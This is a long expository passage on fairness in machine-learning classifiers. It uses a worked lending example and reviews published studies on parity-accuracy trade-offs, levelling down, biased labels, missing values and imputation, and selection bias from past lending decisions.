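
A feature that predicts repayment better than F could raise the 72% accuracy in the lending example. But some of the accuracy lost to parity can't be recovered, however good the features are. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

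As before, p is a group's base rate and q its selection rate. If q is larger than p, the bank makes more loans than there are repayers, so at least a share q − p of the group must be defaulters who get loans. If q is smaller than p, at least a share p − q must be repayers who do not. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |q − p|. Under parity, q is the same in both groups, so

Err_a + Err_b ≥ |q − p_a| + |q − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

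The last step holds because going from one base rate to the other by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 28 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 14% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites this result as a reason to equalise the groups' error rates instead of their selection rates. If the bank may keep some parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. The minimum applies to every method and set of features, and a bank that knew exactly who would repay could reach it. For example, to lend to half of each group, such a bank would refuse 12 repayers in group a and lend to 16 defaulters in group b.

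For ordinary classifiers, the bound can be a poor guide to how much parity increases error. Lending to exactly the people with F gives error rates of 14% and 18%. Their sum, 32 points, already exceeds the bound, even though this rule doesn't satisfy parity. The group-aware rule that achieves parity raises the sum to 56 points. All of the increase is in group b, where the bank refuses 8 repayers instead of 16 but lends to 34 defaulters instead of 2.

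The bound also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that the error rate for the whole population can stay low even when a small group's error rate is high.

They tested their theory on the Adult dataset, in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict each person's sex from the first one's internal values, and they penalised the first whenever the second succeeded. As they strengthened the penalty, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the error to 20.1%. That last increase probably reflects the training method more than a real limit, since the error was by then about twice the theoretical minimum.

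### The region of possible classifiers

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues work out every combination of accuracy and parity gap a classifier could have on a given dataset. They start with a perfect classifier, whose accuracy is 100% and whose parity gap is the difference in base rates, then add mistakes one at a time. Refusing a repayer in group a or lending to a defaulter in group b lowers the gap, and the two opposite mistakes raise it. Every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, but a mistake in the smaller group changes the gap more. The possible combinations form an octagon, and starting with the mistakes that change the gap most traces its outer edge.

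When the groups are equal in size, as in the lending example, the octagon becomes a parallelogram with these corners.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 28 points |
| Lends to all of group a and nobody in group b | 64% | 100 points |
| Always wrong | 0% | −28 points |
| Lends to all of group b and nobody in group a | 36% | −100 points |

The edge of the region crosses a parity gap of zero at 86% accuracy. This agrees with Zhao and Gordon's bound, because error rates that add up to 28 points average 14%.

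Group size affects both how much accuracy is lost to parity and who is made worse off. In one example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the favoured group makes up 30% of the data and has a repayment rate of 80%, compared with 50% in the other group. If a lender starts from the perfect classifier and reaches parity by lending to defaulters in the larger group, accuracy falls by 21 percentage points. If it instead refuses repayers in the favoured group, accuracy falls by only 9 points, so the most accurate solution here makes the favoured group worse off without benefiting the other.

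Few real classifiers come near the edge of the region. The region depends only on the labels and the group sizes, but a bank is also limited by its features. With F alone, it cannot get above 72% under parity. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues likewise found that most of the models they trained fell far short of the edge.

### The perfect-predictor objection

Hardt, Price and Srebro argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a fairness criterion should not rule out a perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches what actually happens. Parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. To satisfy parity in the example with F, a bank with perfect foresight would have to make at least 28 decisions that it knew to be wrong.

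The accuracy lost to parity can grow as predictions improve. In the example, parity lowers a group-aware bank's accuracy by 12 points when the bank knows only F, and by 14 points when it knows everything. Equalized odds doesn't lower accuracy once predictions are perfect, so a lender bound by it has a reason to invest in better ones.

Hardt and colleagues also estimated the cost in money, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay and calculated its highest possible profit under several rules.

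| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true-positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

These figures are illustrative, because the data recorded whether people defaulted on any of their debts and not on a particular loan.

More recently, researchers have questioned whether fairness has to reduce accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases in which collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data improved both fairness and accuracy. But these researchers mostly define fairness as equal error rates, which a perfect model would satisfy. More data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and parity if the true base rates differ.

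### When the labels are biased

The perfect-predictor objection assumes that Y records who would really repay. Cooper, Abrams and Na (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that redlining lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. A classifier that reproduced those labels would appear perfectly accurate. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the measured outcome may be biased.

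When labels are biased, parity can improve accuracy even though it appears to reduce it. Suppose 28 of the 66 recorded defaulters in group b would have repaid, and none of them has F. The true repayment rate is then 62% in both groups.

| Rule | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone with F | 84% | 70% |
| Also lend to half of group b without F | 72% | 72% |

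According to the records, parity lowers accuracy by 12 points, but it actually raises it by 2 points. Parity is still not the most accurate policy, because 55% of people in group b without F would really repay. A bank that knew this would lend to everyone in group b and reach 74% accuracy.

*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar reversal in an experiment on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested against those labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise did worse against the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, and few others contain both kinds of label.

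*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the conflict between fairness and accuracy a false one because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that there are always "ideal" distributions of data for which fairness and accuracy can be maximized together. Their theorem shows that the conflict depends on the data used to measure accuracy, but not that the real population, measured without error, would look like one of those ideal distributions.

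Parity has a practical advantage when labels are biased. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that if a bank sets thresholds to satisfy parity using data with biased labels, the same thresholds satisfy parity on the corrected data, because correcting a label does not change who is selected. But thresholds that equalise true-positive rates on the biased data may not do so on the corrected data.

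The biased-label argument depends on evidence that the records are wrong, and in which direction. It does not apply to what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, where the records are accurate. In that case, some of the extra borrowers would really default, and a defender of parity would have to argue that equal access is worth those defaults.

### Levelling down

Parity does not specify what the common selection rate should be. The bank could refuse 40 people with F in group a instead of making 40 extra loans in group b. Both selection rates would then be 20%, and nobody in group b would gain anything. Accuracy would be 68%, only 4 points lower than at a common rate of 60%, but the bank would make 40 loans instead of 120.

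Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They compare it to Jackson, Mississippi, closing all its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them. The Supreme Court let the closure stand in 1971.

Levelling down is usually unintended. Developers tend to choose the most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint, and accuracy falls least when they change the decisions the model is least sure about. Some of these are acceptances in the favoured group. In the lending example, the model is least sure about people without F, so the most accurate solution is to lend more. If only 75% of people with F would repay, refusing them would reduce accuracy less than lending more, and the most accurate solution would be to level down.

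The bank's financial incentives make levelling down even more likely. Suppose the bank gains 18 on every repaid loan and loses 82 on every default, so that it breaks even at the 82% repayment rate in the credit-score study. On average, a loan then earns 8 if the borrower has F and loses 62 otherwise.

| Rule | Loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone with F | 80 | 640 |
| Parity at 60% | 120 | −1,840 |
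| Parity at 20% | 40 | 320 |

A bank that had to satisfy parity and wanted to maximise its profit would therefore lend to 20% of each group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated levelling down with standard software. They used Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, to run its introductory example on the Adult dataset, but allowed a more complex model. Enforcing parity raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men. They saw the same pattern with AI Fairness 360 on the German Credit dataset. They add that developers often report only the difference between the groups' rates, which conceals whether one rate rose or the other fell.

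Their alternative is to set a minimum selection rate for every group. On Adult, as they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. This reached parity without lowering the rate for men, but it lost more accuracy than the usual method. A lower minimum loses less accuracy but leaves some of the gap. In the lending example, a minimum of 40% would mean 20 extra loans in group b, no extra refusals in group a, an accuracy of 78% and a remaining gap of 20 points.

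However, raising selection rates does not always help the people selected. Mittelstadt and colleagues take their main example from cancer screening, where a false positive leads to an unnecessary check-up. In lending, it leads to a debt that the borrower cannot repay. If the bank lent to 60% of group b, 34 of the 60 borrowers would default.

Sometimes a loss to the favoured group is also unavoidable. If the bank has money for only 80 loans, group b can get more only if group a gets fewer, and parity means 40 loans each. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses because the other group can't be helped without them.

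A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department shows how levelling down can arise in practice. Meta agreed to make the audience for each housing advert resemble, in sex and estimated race, the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta could comply by showing adverts less often to the group that had seen them more. It could also comply by showing an advert repeatedly to the same people, since the settlement counts views rather than viewers.

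Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's system and one without. The system brought audiences closer to the target, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between demographic groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less per person.

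## Missing feature values and the parity gap

A bank has to decide on every applicant, including those who leave a question blank. If blanks are more common in one group, how the bank handles them can create a parity gap even when the bank treats all applicants with complete forms alike.

### How blanks create a gap

Suppose that 10 of the 100 applicants in group a and 50 of the 100 in group b leave the income box blank. The bank lends to half of the people with complete records in each group, which makes 45 loans in group a and 25 in group b. The selection rates depend on how the bank treats the 60 incomplete applications.

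| Incomplete applications | Group a | Group b | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Accept half in each group | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accept all | 55% | 75% | −20 points |

An auditor who looks only at complete records finds a selection rate of 50% in both groups every time.

Let m be the share of a group with a blank, c the selection rate among complete records and r the rate among incomplete ones. If c and r are the same in both groups, each group's selection rate is (1 − m)c + mr, so

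parity gap = (m_b − m_a)(c − r).

In the example, m_b − m_a is 0.4, and c − r is 0.5 or −0.5. The gap is zero only if blanks are equally common in the two groups or the bank accepts incomplete and complete applications at the same rate.

A bank can end up in the top or bottom row without meaning to. Suppose stated incomes have the same distribution in both groups. Of every ten people who answer, four earn 30,000, one earns 35,000, two earn 45,000, two earn 60,000 and one earns 100,000. The bank lends to anyone who earns at least 40,000. If it fills each blank with the most common income, 30,000, it refuses everyone who didn't answer. If it uses the average, 46,500, it accepts them all. Both are routine imputation methods, but they produce 20-point gaps in opposite directions, one in favour of group a and the other in favour of group b.

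The bank could also fill each blank with an income drawn at random from the stated ones. It would then accept about half of the incomplete applications and come close to parity, but each of those decisions would depend on the random draw. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of instability. In their example, someone applies twice for the same job, the employer's software fills in a different salary each time, and the hiring decision changes.

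Parity may be the wrong result here too. If every missing income is low, all 60 applicants would be refused even with complete data. The 20-point gap then reflects a real difference in incomes, and the auditor's finding of parity is misleading.

A bank can use complete-case deletion when it trains a model, but not when it applies the model, because every applicant needs a decision. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore insist on testing models on all records. In 2019 they found that the common fairness toolkits did not support this. AI Fairness 360 dropped incomplete rows, another toolkit dropped whole columns, and a third left the user to remove missing values beforehand. Researchers who used these tools reported parity gaps without accounting for the incomplete records.

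### When the blank is the best predictor

The feature F in the lending example could mean "the credit-history field is filled in". The most accurate rule is still to lend to exactly the people with F, which leaves a parity gap of 40 points.

The bank accepts every complete application and refuses every incomplete one, regardless of the applicant's group. An auditor who checked the two kinds of application separately would find parity in both. The whole gap comes from the difference in how often the two groups leave the field blank.

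The missingness indicator is the bank's best predictor, but it is also a proxy for group membership, since 80 of the 120 people with a missing value belong to group b. A group-blind bank that has to satisfy parity must therefore ignore the indicator.

Imputation can have the same effect. Suppose everyone who fills in the field reports much the same history, and the bank assigns that history to everyone else. All 200 applicants then look alike. A group-blind bank under parity loses no accuracy, because parity already prevented it from using the information that imputation destroys. But a group-aware bank can satisfy parity at 72% accuracy with the indicator and at most 52% without it.

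### When a blank should count against someone

Whether using the indicator is defensible depends largely on why the value is missing. Sometimes the blank itself is informative. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, mention a health survey in which people who have not been ill skip the question about how quickly they got care. Imputing an answer for them would make no sense. Similarly, someone who has never borrowed has no credit history to report, and a lender can reasonably treat this as a fact about the applicant. The lender would do better to record "never borrowed" as a separate value than to group these applicants with those who refused to answer.

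In other cases, the institution caused the value to be missing. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this happens in medicine. Patients with poor access to care have fewer test results. Guidelines written for one group can lead doctors to skip tests in another, as when women with heart failure report fatigue rather than the chest pain that men more often report. Doctors also order tests when they already suspect something, so whether a test was done can be more closely related to the outcome than its result. A model that uses these missing values may predict well, but it can put patients at a disadvantage because they lacked care.

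People also withhold information to protect themselves. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of women who suspect pay discrimination and leave out their current salary in the hope of a better offer. Feng and colleagues cite surveys about drinking, in which missing answers are correlated with alcoholism because of the stigma. The indicator lets a classifier partly recover what these people chose not to reveal. The classifier also treats each of them according to the average for everyone who left the answer blank. In the lending example, the bank refuses all 120 people with a blank, although 24 of them would have repaid.

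Ignoring blanks creates a different problem, which Feng and colleagues warn about: people may hide a value if the classifier treats it worse than a blank. In the income example, a bank that accepts all incomplete applications refuses 70 people who stated their incomes honestly, any of whom could have got a loan by leaving the box empty. Once applicants learn this, the question becomes useless. A bank that refuses all blanks gives people with good incomes a reason to answer, but this only helps those who are able to answer.

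A lender has a reasonable case for counting a blank answer against an applicant if the question is legitimate and anyone could easily answer it. The case is much weaker if the lender's process caused the blank, or if an honest answer would expose the applicant to discrimination. A parity gap can alert an auditor to the issue, but the auditor cannot tell from the gap why answers are missing.

### Smaller gaps among incomplete records

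Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete records in Adult, COMPAS and a list of 1,309 Titanic passengers. For two protected attributes in each dataset, they calculated how much the rate of the favourable outcome differed between groups. The favourable outcome was earning more than $50,000 in Adult, not reoffending in COMPAS and surviving in the Titanic data. In all six cases, the difference was smaller among incomplete records than among complete ones.

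| Dataset and attribute | All rows | Rows with missing values | Complete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.101 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.112 | 0.199 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.092 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.119 |
| Titanic, class | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.312 |
| Titanic, sex | 0.537 | 0.473 | 0.546 |

The figures are differences in base rates, because the parity gap formula was applied to recorded outcomes rather than to a classifier's decisions.

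From these figures, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the incomplete rows were "fairer" and asked why researchers kept throwing them away. But six cases out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each dataset's incomplete rows supply two of the cases. COMPAS also has only 314 such rows. Even if these were half men and half women, and half of them reoffended, the difference between the sexes would have a standard error of nearly 0.06, so the low figure of 0.024 could be largely due to chance.

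Bhatti and colleagues also object that the incomplete rows may simply contain more people, from both groups, who are unlikely to have the favourable outcome. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. If both rates were half as high among people with missing values, the difference would shrink from 20 points to 10, close to what Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found. But the ratio of the two rates would not change, because men would still be almost three times as likely as women to earn that much.

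This explanation is plausible for Adult, at least. According to the dataset's documentation, 23.9% of people earn more than $50,000 when the incomplete rows are included and 24.8% when they are excluded, which implies only about 13% among the incomplete rows. Most of these rows lack both the occupation and the type of employer, so many may describe people without jobs.

In the Titanic data, the difference between first class and the other classes is 0.315 among all passengers, which is larger than the difference among passengers with missing values or among those without. If missing values were equally common in first class and in the other classes, the overall difference would lie between those two. As in the lending example, part of the overall gap comes from who has missing values.

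Arif Khan and colleagues reject the idea that some rows are "fairer" than others, because fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of individual records. They take the same results as a sign that deleting incomplete rows can make a model less fair.

### Deletion and imputation in experiments

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this with decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions about their features. If someone's answer was missing, the tree used another feature that tended to sort people the same way. They trained trees either on all rows or only on complete rows, then measured the parity gap in the trees' decisions on test data that included incomplete rows. They repeated this procedure 100 times.

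Deleting incomplete rows made very little difference. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women was 18.7 points for trees trained on all rows and 18.9 points for trees trained on complete rows, and both had an accuracy of 85.0%. Deletion slightly increased the gap in four of the six cases and reduced it in the other two, but all these changes were small compared with the variation between repetitions. This is unsurprising for Adult and COMPAS, where only 7% and 4% of rows are incomplete.

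They then compared deletion with simple imputation in six types of model. Imputation replaced missing numbers with the average and missing categories with the most common value. It usually made the models more accurate. More accurate models tended to have larger parity gaps, although random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, often gained accuracy from imputation without a larger gap.

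Bhatti and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2025. They started with complete versions of German Credit, Adult and COMPAS and removed values from features that matter for the prediction, such as credit history in German Credit and capital gains in Adult. They used a removal rate of 50% so that any effect would be easy to detect. They removed values in three ways, one for each missingness mechanism. Under MAR, the chance that a value was removed depended only on the protected attribute and was higher for the disadvantaged group.

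They then either deleted the incomplete rows or replaced each missing value with the most common value, a prediction from a regression model, or a value taken from the most similar people. Finally, they trained four types of group-blind model and measured the parity gap and the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

The missingness mechanism had a statistically significant effect on the parity gap in only two of the six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, compared with five for the method of handling missing values. Deletion most often gave the smallest gaps on average, while the largest came from filling in the most common value or values from the most similar people. Among model types, random forests had the smallest gaps on average and logistic regression had the largest. Only the German Credit dataset showed a clear conflict between fairness and accuracy.

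Bhatti and colleagues call the result for deletion reassuring because so many researchers use deletion. However, they tested every model on complete data. In the income example, this would mean that the bank knew all 200 incomes before making its decisions, and neither 20-point gap would appear. Their experiment therefore measures how missing values in the training data affect a model, but not what happens to applicants whose own data are incomplete.

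The design may also explain why deletion did well. If blanks depend only on group membership, the complete rows in each group are still a random sample of that group. Deletion changes the size of the groups in the training data but not the relationship between features and outcomes within them. Filling half of a column with its most common value, by contrast, distorts that relationship.

### What imputation loses

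Feng and colleagues prove that imputing before classifying can reduce accuracy, whatever the imputation method and however much training data there is. Their proof uses an extreme case with a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a positive outcome, and the feature is missing for all 20. The other 80 have a negative outcome, and the feature is "yes" for 40 and "no" for 40. A classifier that predicts a positive outcome exactly when the feature is missing is always right.

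Imputation has to replace the blanks with one of the two values, for example "yes". Only 20 of the 60 people now recorded as "yes" have a positive outcome, so the best prediction is negative for everyone, and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. In general, if the share α of people with a positive outcome is less than a third, imputation lowers accuracy by α.

The theorem is about equalized odds, which both classifiers in this example satisfy. The example also works for parity if the groups have equal base rates, because the perfect classifier then selects 20% of each group and the other selects nobody. If base rates differ, parity rules out the perfect classifier, and imputation may reduce accuracy less, or not at all, as for the group-blind bank in the lending example. The theorem shows that such data can exist, but not that they are common.

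Imputation can be less accurate for one group than for the other, even if blanks occur by chance within each group. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, consider a bank that fills every blank with the single value that minimises the average squared error. The errors in the two groups then differ by

|(w_b − w_a)(μ_b − μ_a)² + σ_a² − σ_b²|,

where w is a group's share of all the blanks, μ is its average income and σ² is the variance of its incomes.

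Suppose that the average income is 50,000 in group a and 40,000 in group b, that the variances are equal, and that there are again 10 blanks in group a and 50 in group b. The best single value is about 41,700, which is 8,300 too low for the average person in group a but only 1,700 too high for the average person in group b, so the group with fewer blanks gets the worse estimates. But a real bank doesn't know the missing incomes and would probably use the average of the stated ones, about 46,400. This is 3,600 too low for group a and 6,400 too high for group b, so group b gets the worse estimates. If the bank lends to people who earn at least 45,000, it refuses all 60 people with missing incomes when it uses the first value and lends to all of them when it uses the second.

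Jeong and colleagues identify two more risks. In their results, a model is fair if it performs equally well for both groups, which is a different requirement from parity. First, the user of a model may fill in blanks differently from its developer, perhaps because the developer kept the original averages private. A model that was fair in training can then become unfair in use. Second, the right imputation depends on the type of model. They prove that for some data, every imputation that allows one type of model to be both fair and accurate prevents another type from being both. Cleaning the data before choosing a model can therefore fail.

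### Classifying without imputation

To avoid these risks, Jeong and colleagues train decision trees that can handle blanks directly. When a tree tests whether an applicant earns at least 40,000, it sends everyone with a blank to the "yes" side or everyone to the "no" side, whichever works better. It can also test whether the value is missing. In the income example, a tree with only the income test would put all 60 incomplete applications on the same side, producing one of the two 20-point gaps. It would need other features to separate these applicants.

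Their algorithm, Fair MIP Forest, chooses trees that minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for unfairness, then combines the predictions of several trees by vote. They compared it with existing fairness methods that use imputation, on Adult, COMPAS and a survey of more than 23,000 American high-school students. For Adult and COMPAS, they erased values at different rates in each group, choosing rates at which an ordinary tree would show a clear disparity. The student survey already had many missing values. Feng and colleagues report that the education level of a second parent or carer is missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from under-represented minorities.

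Jeong and colleagues measured the gap in false-positive rates on Adult and in false-negative rates on COMPAS and the student survey, rather than the parity gap. On COMPAS, their method was more accurate than the other methods at the same level of fairness. On Adult, it tied with an existing method combined with average imputation. On the student survey, it was the most accurate when they allowed a larger gap, but an existing method achieved a smaller gap. An earlier tree algorithm penalized the parity gap, so developers could probably adapt Jeong and colleagues' method to parity.

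Feng and colleagues instead make existing fairness methods work with missing values. Their simplest technique sets each blank to zero and adds indicators that record which values are missing. In a model that adds up weighted features, this amounts to learning the best value to impute. For example, if the score rises by 0.2 for every thousand of income and by 8 when income is missing, the model treats a blank like an income of 40,000.

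A more flexible version also changes the weights of the other features, so that a person's job can count for more when income is missing. A third technique clusters people by which values they lack and trains a separate model for each cluster. It requires every cluster to contain enough people from each group. For other types of model, such as random forests, another method trains many fair classifiers on resampled data with missing-value indicators and combines their predictions. Choosing at random among classifiers that all satisfy parity provably preserves parity, and the same is true of equalized odds.

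Feng and colleagues' experiments again measured differences in error rates rather than parity. When values were missing completely at random or at random, their techniques did about as well as imputation. When values were missing not at random, the indicators and the flexible version did clearly better than imputation, especially in accuracy. But Feng and colleagues had made some of this missingness depend on the outcome. In COMPAS, they deleted the number of previous convictions for 40% of people who reoffended and 10% of those who did not, so the indicator helped predict reoffending.

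The student survey is a better test because its missing values occurred naturally. With one fairness method, all three techniques beat imputation. With another, the indicators helped only slightly, and the flexible version improved accuracy but reduced fairness.

These gains may not bring the groups closer to parity. A missing-value indicator can help a classifier separate positive from negative outcomes in both groups and still widen the parity gap, because it is also a proxy for group membership. Developers who need parity would have to measure each group's selection rate directly.

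### Imputing separately for each group

If the groups have different averages, an obvious remedy is to fill each group's blanks with its own average. But if every blank in group a becomes 50,000 and every blank in group b becomes 40,000, the income column can reveal to a group-blind bank who belongs to which group.

Jeanselme and colleagues prove that separate averages can also make the estimates worse. Suppose that doctors weigh patients in one group only if they look overweight. The recorded weights average 90 kg in that group and 80 kg in the whole population, but the group's unweighed patients average 70 kg. As an estimate for those patients, the group's own average is off by 20 kg and the population average by 10 kg. If doctors had weighed a random half of the group, its own average would have been the better choice. Analysts cannot tell from the recorded weights alone which situation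 applies.

They then studied 36,296 intensive-care patients in MIMIC III, a widely used set of hospital records. They used the latest results of 67 laboratory tests to predict which patients would die within the following week. No patient had every test, so many results were missing. They assumed the hospital could give priority to 30% of patients and calculated how often the model failed to prioritise someone who would die.

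Filling in missing values with one average for everyone gave almost the same overall performance as using separate averages for Black and other patients. The probability that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived was 0.745 with the single average and 0.744 with separate averages. But this routine choice reversed which group was worse off. With a single average, the model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients, and with separate averages it missed a larger share.

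The indicators also had mixed effects. When Jeanselme and colleagues added them to a more advanced imputation method, the overall figure rose from 0.736 to 0.785. When the imputation was also group-specific, this combination gave the smallest difference in performance between ethnic groups but the largest between patients with public and private insurance. Neither of their measures is parity. They recommend trying several imputation methods and reporting how the conclusions about fairness change.

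### Newer benchmarks

*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) notes that comprehensive benchmarks are still relatively scarce. One of the largest is *Still More Shades of Null* (2024, revised 2025), in which Arif Khan and colleagues ran 29,736 experiments combining 15 techniques for handling missing values with seven datasets and six types of model. Their definition of fairness is broader than parity and covers differences between groups in both imputation quality and model performance.

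They criticise earlier studies for deleting values from randomly chosen rows and columns. In their own experiments, they chose features that people might plausibly withhold and, where possible, made missing values more common in disadvantaged groups. They also mixed the three missingness mechanisms in one dataset and tested models on data with a different mechanism from the training data.

No technique was best in every setting, and making imputation equally accurate for both groups did not make the resulting models fairer. This fits the income example, where a small difference in the imputed value can move all the incomplete applications across the threshold, while a much larger error may change no decisions.

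A bank's parity gap can also change when different people leave blanks, even if its model stays the same. Suppose the bank refuses all incomplete applications and then rewrites its form, so that only 10 people in group b leave the income box blank instead of 50. If it still lends to half of those who answer, the selection rate in group b rises from 25% to 45%, the same as in group a. With the new form, the rates would also be equal if the bank accepted all incomplete applications, at 55% in both groups. Collecting the missing answers therefore removes this kind of gap whichever way the bank treats blanks, if the new answers resemble the old ones.

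## Missing records, outcomes and group labels

To calculate a parity gap, a bank needs to know who applied and which group each applicant belongs to. An applicant who leaves the income box blank still appears in the bank's files, but someone the bank refused ten years ago may not, because many lenders keep full records only for the people they accepted. Other lenders have complete files but have never recorded anyone's race.

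### Records removed by past decisions

In the lending example, 60 people in group a and 20 in group b have the feature F, and a bank that lends to exactly these people has a parity gap of 40 points. If a bank tests this rule before adopting it, and its data cover only past borrowers, the gap it measures depends on whom it accepted in the past.

| People in the data | Selection rate, group a | Selection rate, group b | Parity gap |
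|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Only people with F | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone in group a, only people with F in group b | 60% | 100% | −40 points |

In the last row, the bank used to be stricter with group b. Only that group's strongest applicants are in the data, so the new rule seems to favour group b. If the bank tried to correct this by lending to only 12 of the 20 people with F in group b, both selection rates in its data would be 60%. Among all applicants, the rates would be 60% and 12%, and the real gap would grow from 40 points to 48.

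In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) explain this kind of error in four steps, using a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

1. An applicant's features X affect the past decision D, which is 1 if the bank granted a loan. X also affects whether the person repays (Y). The past decision may depend on the group A as well.
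2. D determines what the data contain. If D = 1, the whole row (X, A and Y) is present, and if D = 0, the whole row is absent.
3. The new classifier's decision Ŷ depends on X too, so D and Ŷ have a common cause. People who got loans in the past are more likely to have F, and the new classifier is therefore more likely to accept them.
4. Looking at one group at a time does not remove this link, because people within a group differ in X.

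The training data therefore give P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A, D = 1), the selection rate among people the bank previously accepted, whereas parity concerns P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A), the rate among all applicants. The two rates could be equal by chance, or if the bank had accepted people at random within each group. Otherwise they differ, and collecting more records of past borrowers does not remove the difference.

To measure the effect, Goel and colleagues deleted records from the Adult and COMPAS training data. They trained a simple classifier and removed everyone whose predicted chance of the favourable outcome was below 6% in Adult or 55% in COMPAS. They left the test data complete, then applied a method that satisfies parity by changing borderline decisions.

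| Dataset | Parity gap, incomplete training data | Parity gap, complete test data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.039 | −0.114 |
| COMPAS | 0.023 | −0.265 |

A negative figure means the disadvantaged group had the lower selection rate. On COMPAS, the method seemed to favour that group slightly, but on the complete data the group's selection rate was 26.5 points lower than the other group's.

Results on training and test data can also differ for other reasons, such as overfitting. A second comparison is less affected by this problem because it uses the same complete test data throughout. Goel and colleagues took a method that weights training records so that group and outcome are unrelated, and trained it with and without the deletions. The deletions widened the gap from 7 points to 24 on Adult and from 12 to 23 on COMPAS. Goel and colleagues tried only one deletion rule per dataset, so the size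 of the effect could be quite different with other rules or datasets.

### Missing outcomes

Statistical parity does not use outcomes, so a bank can still check it when only the outcomes are missing. A bank that accepted 80 of 200 applicants knows only whether those 80 repaid. If it kept all 200 application forms, it can run any new classifier on them and compute each group's selection rate. It cannot do this if it threw away the forms of the 120 people it rejected.

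A lender can avoid missing records by keeping rejected applications, and Goel and colleagues recommend better data collection for this reason.

The bank still needs outcomes to predict who will repay. Whether past borrowers are enough depends on how the bank made its earlier decisions. If software made them from recorded features alone, people with the same features repay at the same rate whether or not the bank accepted them, so the bank can learn that rate from its borrowers. It must still have accepted some people with each combination of features. If it never lent to anyone without F, it has no evidence that 20% of them would repay. If a loan officer also relied on something unrecorded that affects repayment directly, the bank cannot learn the rate from its borrowers. In either case, the borrowers' records don't show how common each feature is among all applicants, which the parity gap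 depends on.

One solution is to enforce parity on the current applicants instead of the training data. Goel and colleagues designed a method that does this for selection in several stages, such as a CV screening followed by an interview. At each stage, it uses past data to estimate each applicant's chance of success, then selects the most promising people from the current pool, subject to parity and a limit on how many can be selected. In simulated two-stage selections on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, it performed about as well as a method that was given the full distribution of features. But it uses each applicant's group to decide, so a group-blind bank could not adopt it.

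### Unfairness that remains after correction

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied the same problem for equalized odds and for a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. A classifier adjusted to be fair on incomplete data can still be unfair to the people it is used on, which Kallus and Zhou call residual unfairness.

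For example, the bank that used to accept everyone in group a but only people with F in group b has data on 62 repayers from group a, 54 of whom have F, and 18 from group b, all of whom have F. Its data don't include the 16 people in group b who would repay but lack F.

| True-positive rate | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to people with F, past borrowers | 87% | 100% |
| Lending to people with F, all applicants | 87% | 53% |
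| After equalising the rates among past borrowers, all applicants | 87% | 46% |

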